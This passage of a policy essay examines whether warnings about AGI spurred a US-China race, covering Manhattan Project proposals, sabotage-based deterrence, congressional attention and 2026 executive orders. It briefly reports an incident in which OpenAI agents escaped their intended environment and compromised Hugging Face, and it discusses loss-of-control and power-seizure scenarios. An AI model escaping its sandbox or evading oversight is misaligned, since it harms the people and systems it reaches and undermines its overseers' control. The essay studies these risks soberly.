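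Some of President Biden's concern about AI apparently came from a film that had no connection to safety campaigners or the Chinese. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself, and that he had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

In Britain, the path from a warning to an institution was more direct. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, the investor who had written about AI nationalism in 2018, published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to build "God-like AI". In June the government put him in charge of the taskforce that became its safety institute. Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, disliked Hogarth's phrase but brought it to the US Senate, in a statement that opened with a heading about fears of God-like AI and traced most doomsday scenarios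 to the kind of system he described. Even a rebuttal can be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it draws attention to the idea it disputes.

Senators held nine private forums on AI, including one about doomsday scenarios. The Senate AI Working Group said the forums had informed its policy roadmap of May 2024. In the roadmap, the senators asked for work on how likely AGI was and how dangerous it might be, and endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research, a figure Schmidt's commission had proposed three years earlier. They therefore supported more AI research after hearing warnings of catastrophe, although the spending target owed more to concern about China than to the forums.

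### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a safety team at OpenAI until the company dismissed him, published a long series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would follow soon after. He expected the US government to take over the work by about 2028. The essays were far from discreet about AGI. He wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", so America had to get there before China.

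In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

The two documents appeared five months apart, use the same analogy, name the same rival and reach the same conclusion. These similarities don't show that one document influenced the other. Congress had set up the commission in 2000 to look for dangers in the relationship with China, so the commission was already likely to see a new technology as a contest. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI among those who had made a case similar to Aschenbrenner's that year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". A commissioner could have picked up the idea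 from Aschenbrenner, from either company or from the newspapers.

The proposal had little immediate effect. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not yet changed American military and industrial policy much. Most politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China rather than superintelligence in particular.

A year later President Trump signed an order creating the "Genesis Mission". In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, he compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order also describes the United States as in a decisive race, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. Trump had adopted the commission's comparison but not its goal of acquiring AGI. The mission's purpose was to speed up scientific discovery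 by bringing together the government's AI infrastructure.

### Two strategies from one premise

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the beliefs of those who favour racing to build superintelligence, and try to show that these beliefs lead to a different conclusion. The case for racing depends on assuming that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed enough to know this.

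If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, because a decisive advantage would have to defeat its nuclear deterrent. China would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to overpower a nuclear state could also overpower its own makers if they lost control of it, and a hurried project is more likely to lose control. If the makers kept control, whoever commanded the system would have more power than a democracy's checks and balances could restrain.

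One paper concludes that the race to build AGI is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that nobody race and races only if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. States could therefore hold back if each could check that the other was doing so.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with Katzke and Futerman that a bid for dominance threatens everyone, but they rely on sabotage rather than trust to prevent one. (Dan Hendrycks runs a safety non-profit, Schmidt is the former commission chair, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which sold AI services to the Pentagon.) A state that tries to build superintelligence alone may lose control of it or succeed, and either outcome endangers its rivals. The rivals therefore have a strong reason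 to wreck the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. If every state knows this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The disagreement is partly about whether anyone could verify restraint. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would stand apart from the rest of the economy. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe are discussing AI's uses, while Katzke and Futerman have a single large project in mind. Vaynman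 and Volpe's view looks closer to the truth, since the strongest systems have so far come from companies that sell them to the public.

Both strategies are hard to reconcile with discretion, although Katzke and Futerman make part of the case for it. They say that a state that does not know what superintelligence could do has no motive to race for it, and they list a rival's ignorance as one way that a project might avoid provoking a war. But their hopes for cooperation depend on states understanding the dangers, and an American project large enough to matter would give the secret away. Deterrence by sabotage depends even more on informed rivals, because a government will not threaten to destroy a data centre it sees no reason to fear.

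Hendrycks and colleagues want to guard model weights closely, to keep them from terrorists, while discussing the strategic stakes in public. Biosecurity specialists had mostly settled on a similar approach.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, points out that a leader may order a preventive attack because of a mistaken belief about AGI. An exaggerated claim that a rival is close to a decisive advantage could therefore do as much harm as a true one.

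### Counting members of Congress

In June 2025 a House committee held a hearing on AI competition with China, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's senior Democrat opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix*. *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes one observer's view that the supposedly routine session became the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever held.

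This hearing is unusually good evidence that a warning changed what officials said. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Jill Tokuda told the witness Mark Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. She then asked whether any state, including her own, might lose control of it. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Both were responding to a person in the room, but their remarks don't show how long the fear lasted or how it affected their votes.

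Beall works for the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress to prepare for AGI. The network also runs the tracker that, by mid-2026, listed 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The network benefits from a rising count, which suggests that its lobbying works and that the subject is becoming respectable. Some of the statements it counts may be replies to its own staff.

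An advocate who cites the tracker puts the doubling time at about five and a half months, but that rate cannot have held for the whole period. At that rate, the handful of members in early 2023, say five, would have grown to all 535 by spring 2026. Going from five to 40 in about three and a half years means doubling roughly every 14 months, though growth may have sped up recently.

An independent count in January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI*, came to about 20. It used one language model to search for members' statements and another to score them, and it warns that the results are subjective and noisy. The scores showed no partisan divide. The two counts used different methods, so they do not show that the number doubled in six months.

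The January count is more useful as evidence of the kind of interest members took. Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal took both AGI and its dangers seriously, while Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, the sort of officials Campos had in mind in 2022, took AGI seriously but worried only about losing a race to China.

The campaign group ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the risk of extinction. That figure doesn't show whether the briefings had any effect, such as changing a vote.

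### Mythos and the order Trump first cancelled

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* says the news drew the attention of a Congress that had paid little attention to AI since the Senate's closed briefings. According to an Associated Press report republished by the Office of Rep. Min, the conversation at a House roundtable that month quickly turned to whether AI might dwarf every other challenge facing the country.

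The executive branch acted sooner than Congress. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would have had the government review powerful models for up to 90 days, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. R&D World reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had telephoned to argue that the review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that Trump gave a similar reason, his concern that the policy could weaken America's lead.

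Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order on 2 June. Under it, companies are asked to voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it widely. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called this a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. The order also includes a promise of "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026).

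The order's content is better evidence of what prompted it than its date is. Much of it concerns defending government computers, which is much more likely if officials were responding to Mythos than if they were worried about losing control of AGI. The telephone calls are also evidence. Three men with money in AI used the race with China to argue for weakening a safety measure, which didn't require them to believe in AGI, and they succeeded within hours.

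Three days after the order, Trump signed a directive on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the directive also mentions agreements from May to put eight companies' AI on the military's classified networks. Government attention to AI thus produced both regulation and militarisation in the same week.

Mythos's effect in Beijing is harder to judge, because China's leaders settle such questions in private. Their published policy before Mythos did not suggest an all-out race to AGI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The following month the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines set targets for AI use by people and businesses, with adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A state can publish such targets while running a secret project. Still, on the public evidence, American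 officials, who cited China as the reason for hurrying, were more interested in AGI than China's leaders were.

### September 2026

By autumn, some of the strongest warnings were coming from AI companies. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. The same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development.

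The following week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) connects such fears to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic employees warned the same week that AI could end humanity. According to Common Dreams, one of them, Samuel Marks, said developers carried on despite the danger because they wanted to make money and thought they were racing rivals who would be less careful or would misuse the technology.

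Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes how quickly politicians responded. A House Democrat told him that Congress should act with urgency. Sanders quoted one of the Anthropic warnings and said it was why he would soon introduce his bill. He had announced the bill the week before, so the warning cannot have given him the idea, though it may have helped him promote it. Most officials leave no such dated record, so historians who rely on their stated reasons will sometimes mistake the order of events.

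OpenAI also lobbied Congress. It contacted congressional offices on 9 September to urge legislation, and its strategy included mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. When Congress returned on 14 September, members faced urgent warnings but agreed on little, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set out their proposals for a superintelligence ban and a Department of Artificial Intelligence, Roll Call reports in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

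Trump, by contrast, signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The administration announced an accord with AI companies alongside the order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

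On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's efforts. The Director of National Intelligence leads it, and Vance and the Treasury Secretary are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump wrote in a post that its task was to keep America ahead in a technology many people considered "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet" (quoted in ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

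In 2016, the White House decided that superintelligence should barely affect policy. Ten years later, President Trump had put an intelligence chief in charge of winning the race for it. Trump may have meant little more by the new term than "very good AI", and a task force is much cheaper than a Manhattan Project.

Pressure for restraint has also continued. In November the Center for American Progress published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which called for a joint committee to address the danger of AI that automates AI research.

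### Did safety advocates start the race?

Some critics blame the AI safety movement for much of this. For years, they say, its members told people that superintelligence was coming soon and would be immensely powerful. They argue that officials were bound to remember the power, forget the danger and try to build it before China did. On this view, a government convinced that AI is crucial to the future will develop it for its armed forces, as it has done with other powerful technologies.

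Aschenbrenner is the critics' best example. He worked for a fund run by effective altruists before joining OpenAI's safety team, and he then told the country's leaders that AGI would decide who ruled the world. Even stronger evidence comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted to shut OpenAI down, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but he was well placed to know about his own company.

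Those who doubt that warnings from safety advocates drew governments' attention to AGI can point to the timing. China published its plan without any visible help from people worried about AGI. The largest bursts of official activity followed ChatGPT and Mythos, and Anthropic would have had to explain Mythos to the government even if no philosopher had ever written about superintelligence. Companies that need billions of dollars also have strong reasons to tell investors and officials that their technology will change the world. Many safety advocates had kept quiet because they feared attracting this attention, so it is unfair to blame them all.

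Warnings also led to Hogarth's institute and the Bletchley declaration, which China signed. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, although this probably owed more to old fears about nuclear accidents than to new ones about AGI. Some of these gains proved fragile. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name.

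The second reading is more convincing for military interest in AI generally, because that interest existed before officials took AGI seriously. The first reading is stronger for the narrower idea that AGI is a single prize that justifies a crash programme. Safety advocates developed that idea and Aschenbrenner popularised it, but companies were repeating it by the time the commission wrote its report.

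Altman's remark makes the two readings hard to separate. If warnings about AGI helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI, then AlphaGo and ChatGPT are partly results of those warnings, and it is no longer a complete defence of the warnings to say that products would have alerted governments anyway. Without those warnings, Google or a Chinese company might have built a similar chatbot a year later, or five years later. The people who favoured discretion mostly wanted to delay governments' interest, not to keep them ignorant for ever, so they would most need to know how long the delay would have been. The dates of speeches and executive orders don't show this, because the most important warnings may have been those that reached a few investors and founders between about 2010 and 2015, when hardly any officials were listening.

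## Where the comparison with states and AGI holds and where it fails

Altman's remark about Yudkowsky suggests that warnings about AGI can attract people who want to build it, much as warnings about germ weapons may have attracted al-Qaeda. Whether the same caution makes sense for governments depends on how similar the two cases are in other ways.

| Feature | Terrorists and pathogens | States and AGI |
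|---|---|---|
| Attention | A few people can investigate a few weapons | Large staffs, but leaders have little time |
| Content of the warning | Germs are deadly and easy to make | AGI could bring decisive power |
| Means to act on it | Usually inadequate | Ample in large states |
| Stopping later | Fairly easy | Hard |
| The defender | Separate from the attacker | Often the same government |
| Other ways to find out | Books and news | Advertising, analysts and spies |
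| Bargaining | Almost impossible | Possible, since most states want to survive |
| Feared harm | Deliberate attack | Deliberate use, and accidents by well-meaning builders |

### Where it holds

Bostrom's search argument assumes an adversary who can look closely at only a few options. Governments employ thousands of analysts, but a president or minister can attend to only a few subjects at a time. In September 2026, amid new warnings that superintelligent models could destroy humanity, American officials hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi Jinping's visit. According to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), AI instead shared a preparatory meeting with trade and other issues. If AI had to share time with other issues even then, a persuasive warning could have raised its priority considerably in 2012.

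The claim that AGI would give a state decisive power is also easy to pass on. An official can repeat it without understanding any AI system, just as Zawahiri needed no training in microbiology to see why germs might be useful. But the claim about AGI is harder to test. Al-Qaeda spent a few thousand dollars and found that germ weapons were not easy to make, whereas a government might have to build AGI to learn that it had overestimated the technology. Specialists do have doubts, but an official who hears only the claim can't discover them through a cheap experiment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. It also cites other analysts who think spying would soon wipe out any lead.

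States also have the means to act on a warning, which makes it more dangerous to give them one. A rich government that wants AGI can buy chips, hire researchers and, if necessary, take over a company. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a discovery but not make it themselves. A wealthy state that has no leading AI company and has not yet thought about AGI fits in that zone, whereas al-Qaeda was not capable enough to be in it.

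Once a state has started a programme, it may find it hard to stop. Zawahiri dropped his first specialist within about a year, but the Soviet germ weapons programme continued for decades, even after officers considered closing it. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and carried on after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear that Germany would not get a bomb, but few colleagues followed. William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, thinks anyone in a race should write down in advance the conditions for leaving it. Nixon gave up germ weapons, but the United States still had nuclear ones, whereas a state that believed AGI was decisive would have no substitute.

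### The racer is also the regulator

An official who finds a weakness in a country's defences against disease can tell hospitals and vaccine makers without telling al-Qaeda. A warning about AGI can't be shared this selectively within a single country, because the government that might race to build AGI is also the only body that can make every company follow the same rules, inspect data centres or sign a treaty. Keeping the warning from the government to avoid a race also prevents it from using those powers in response.

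This makes confidential briefings less useful than they first appear. In Ding's model, a confidential channel works well because the defenders hear the warning and the rival doesn't. A private briefing in Washington might likewise keep a warning from Beijing for a while, but probably not from the Pentagon. A speaker could approach a commerce department instead of a defence ministry, but information is hard to contain once anyone in a government has it.

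Companies could restrain themselves without government help, but each would worry about its competitors. By September 2026, even OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements.

### Advertising and disbelief

Several companies tell investors, customers and job applicants that they are building AGI, whereas no company advertises germ weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, two years before ChatGPT's release. A few worried researchers cannot hide something that so many organisations openly want to build.

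Governments might also notice without the advertising, as Flyorov detected the American bomb project from the absence of published papers. But they might not believe what they notice. In 1941 Stalin discounted many warnings that Germany was about to invade, much as the White House set AGI aside in 2016. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

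Officials have good reason to treat a company's predictions about AGI as marketing, so a warning from somebody with nothing to sell could still matter. People who keep quiet about AGI can't hide the idea, but they can avoid lending it their credibility. Unfortunately, warnings about the danger then get less support from credible people.

Rendall and colleagues point out that a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy is less likely to start a war to prevent it. But the same government may also ignore the risk of losing control.

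### Rivals can bargain

Al-Qaeda wanted to kill large numbers of people and had little interest in a treaty that would stop it. Most states want to survive, so rival states have something to negotiate about.

In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue's name is less significant than it sounds. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), calls it an AI dialogue. In November, Trump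 and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Warnings seem to have encouraged the United States and China to negotiate as well as compete. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that concerns about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting, even though it got little time in the preparatory talks. The two countries had held no official talks on AI since 2024. The agreements are modest, and Trump announced his task force for staying ahead of other countries just over a week after the dialogue.

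For a bargain to last, both sides need to take the danger seriously. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states pause if they fear losing control enough. When they fear it less, the result depends partly on how far apart they are:

- If they fear it much less than losing the race, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
- If they fear it somewhat more than that, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other.
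- In some lopsided races, the leader pauses out of caution and the other state races to overtake it.

States act on what they believe about the danger, so a warning that convinced only the leading state might produce the lopsided result. This is a reason to warn both governments, or at least to be careful about warning only one.

Cooperating on safety can also reveal things a state would rather hide. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of research into how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure. To take part, the country might have to tell its rival how that infrastructure works.

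### Accidents by people who mean well

Learning that a germ could kill millions may encourage a terrorist to seek it, but learning that AGI could kill everyone, including a minister's own family, gives the minister a reason to hesitate. In Ding's model, proof of a hazard likewise makes rushing less attractive to the rival, which speeds up only when the apparent progress of the laboratory giving the warning outweighs the danger.

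Shevlane and Dafoe treat unintended harm by careless builders separately from deliberate misuse, in an appendix. For this kind of harm, the warning about mirror bacteria, aimed largely at well-meaning scientists, is a better precedent than Zawahiri's memo. Several of the 72 AGI programmes found in 2020 had leaders who dismissed safety concerns, and silence would not have changed their minds.

As Campos feared, warnings about accidents can still encourage a race if officials think their own country would be more careful. Rendall and colleagues describe how Aschenbrenner used the danger of misaligned AI to argue that America should get well ahead, so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. They object that he assumes China would not attack first and Washington would treat safety as an important goal.

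### How the balance differs by field

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly to discourage AI researchers from copying the habits of computer security. Experts in that field often favour disclosing flaws because somebody can usually fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers cannot assume a fix will be available. They contrast software with fields such as biology and nuclear weapons, where a fix may be slow or impossible. Some harms from AI, such as convincing fake videos, work by deceiving people, and that vulnerability is also hard to fix.

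A large government in 2026 would almost certainly have the general idea of AGI anyway, but it usually wouldn't have the weights of another country's best model. Considering what a government would have anyway ("counterfactual possession") therefore favours talking about the idea while guarding the weights.

Later work has looked more closely at who learns of a disclosure and how they respond. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that the results of tests for dangerous capabilities often reflect a model's overall ability. Publishing them could therefore show competitors that they are behind and tempt them to sacrifice safety, the problem Ding later modelled.

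Research on cyberattacks also complicates the idea that each field has one fixed balance between attack and defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organisations that are slow to defend themselves, which even a good patch can't protect until it is installed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI ones, while attackers can use whatever works. It says the balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that working out which side the balance favours is not very useful, since the goal is to shift it towards defence either way.

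Governments make or influence many of those choices, so a warning to a government can change the balance between attack and defence. In their questions, however, Shevlane and Dafoe mostly take the available defences as given.

### A state that would come late, soon or anyway

A warning reduces the overall risk only if better defence cuts the risk from each attempt by a fraction greater than d/(p + d), where p is the chance of an attempt without the warning and d is the amount the warning adds to that chance. Timing can be included by defining an "attempt" as a crash programme to build AGI that begins before researchers know how to make it safe. A warning then counts as harmful if it causes a programme to start before that point instead of after it. The figures in this table are made up to illustrate the break-even condition.

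| When the state would start without a warning | p | d | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, probably after researchers have solved safety | 10% | 40 points | More than 80% |
| Soon, probably before they have | 80% | 10 points | More than 11% |
| Anyway, because it has already started | 100% | 0 points | Any cut at all |

The case for silence is strong for a state that would start late. Officials who are warned of a catastrophe very early and then see nothing happen for ten years may also stop listening just as the danger becomes real. But for a state that would start soon, even a modest improvement in safety could justify the warning.

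Unlike a terrorist looking for a deadly weapon, a state may also become less likely to make an attempt after the warning. If the warning lowered that chance from 80% to 70% for the state that would start soon, expected harm would fall even without better defence, provided each remaining attempt became no more than 14% more dangerous.

The United States probably belonged in the "late" row in 2012 and is now much closer to the "anyway" row. China is harder to place. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if American talk of a race takes hold. They also note that even the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country committed to winning a race. The same statements about AGI could therefore have little effect on the United States but a large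 one on China.

### Who may decide to keep quiet?

Even if silence about AGI worked, a small group might have no right to choose it. AGI could affect everyone, and no one elected the researchers who foresaw it. A government cannot regulate or refuse a technology it has never seriously considered.

Saunders argues that people making decisions that could lead to disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can. He would set an "extremely high bar" for keeping a legislature uninformed. There should be a specific threat, based on active intelligence, and not just the possibility that enemies might learn something. He also suggests asking about several hypothetical situations before any of them is possible, which need not reveal what is really going on. This approach would have suited AGI well in 2012.

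The best reply is that a private person who says nothing does not take a decision away from anyone. Officials can read the same books, and nobody has a general duty to volunteer a speculative opinion about a future weapon. Elected governments answer only to their own voters, but a race would endanger people everywhere. Once a government takes an interest, the person who warned it may have no say in what happens next.

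Saunders supplies the evidence for this last point. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. In 1945 Szilard organised a petition urging President Truman to offer Japan terms before using atomic weapons, but Truman never received it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

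This is a good defence of a lone researcher whose arguments rest on published work. It is much weaker for an adviser who gets a direct question from a minister, or for a company employee who has seen a dangerous system that outsiders don't know about. It is also weaker if everyone who understands the subject agrees to keep quiet, because officials then have nobody to ask. The usual remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to coordinate before speaking, which may prevent a reckless disclosure but also shut out the public.

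### The argument against building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project considers a company that has already built AGI. He guesses that the public typically learns about a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer before telling the public, because they would fear a backlash, competitors and being shut down by the government. Meanwhile, they would use the AGI to automate their research and build more powerful systems.

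Only a few dozen people would be assessing whether these systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up with misaligned systems that they believed were safe. If the systems obeyed them, the same few people would have enough power to take over the government.

Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would achieve little. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but Soviet spies found out. He expects China to learn about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. He wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and to publish a "safety case" explaining why they think the public is not in danger. A safety case would do little to help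 a rival go faster. He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into finding problems.

Kokotajlo's estimates are guesses. He thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. If China is not yet racing, news of an American AGI could still start a crash programme there. But a leak could also start one, and secrecy would meanwhile have prevented outsiders from checking whether the system was safe.

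The argument applies only partly to discretion about AGI, because a researcher in 2012 had no AGI to conceal. But it does show a problem with warning officials privately. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the White House knows the secret but Congress does not, so someone who briefs only the executive branch may help create the small, unaccountable group he fears. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that a race would push development into secrecy and deny the public a say in it.

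### Three degrees of discretion

A person who wants to be careful about AGI could withhold technical methods, avoid describing AGI as a race, or say nothing about the risk. These choices have very different drawbacks.

Withholding methods, such as model weights and training code, can keep them from people who could not produce them on their own, but it does not stop a government from learning that AGI may be dangerous. Outside safety researchers need some way to study the models, and Kokotajlo's proposal for monitored access would let them do so without receiving the weights.

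Avoiding race framing means telling officials that AGI may be powerful and dangerous without presenting it as a prize that a rival is about to take. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people and companies associated with the United States have created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Saunders warns against racing one's own shadow, and says that anyone who invokes a Chinese threat should consult people who track the construction of Chinese data centres. Roussel and colleagues find that states are keener to race when they are sure that superintelligence is possible, so speakers should be honest about their doubts. Speakers who avoid race framing may lose the interest of officials who care mainly about China. But if there is good evidence that a rival is racing, leaving it out would be misleading.

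Staying silent about the risk has the largest drawback, because officials will still hear about AGI's power from companies that want to sell it. Silence made more sense when few officials had heard of AGI and nobody could tell them what to do about it. A researcher today can keep training code private, decline to speculate about China's plans, and still tell a minister that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system.
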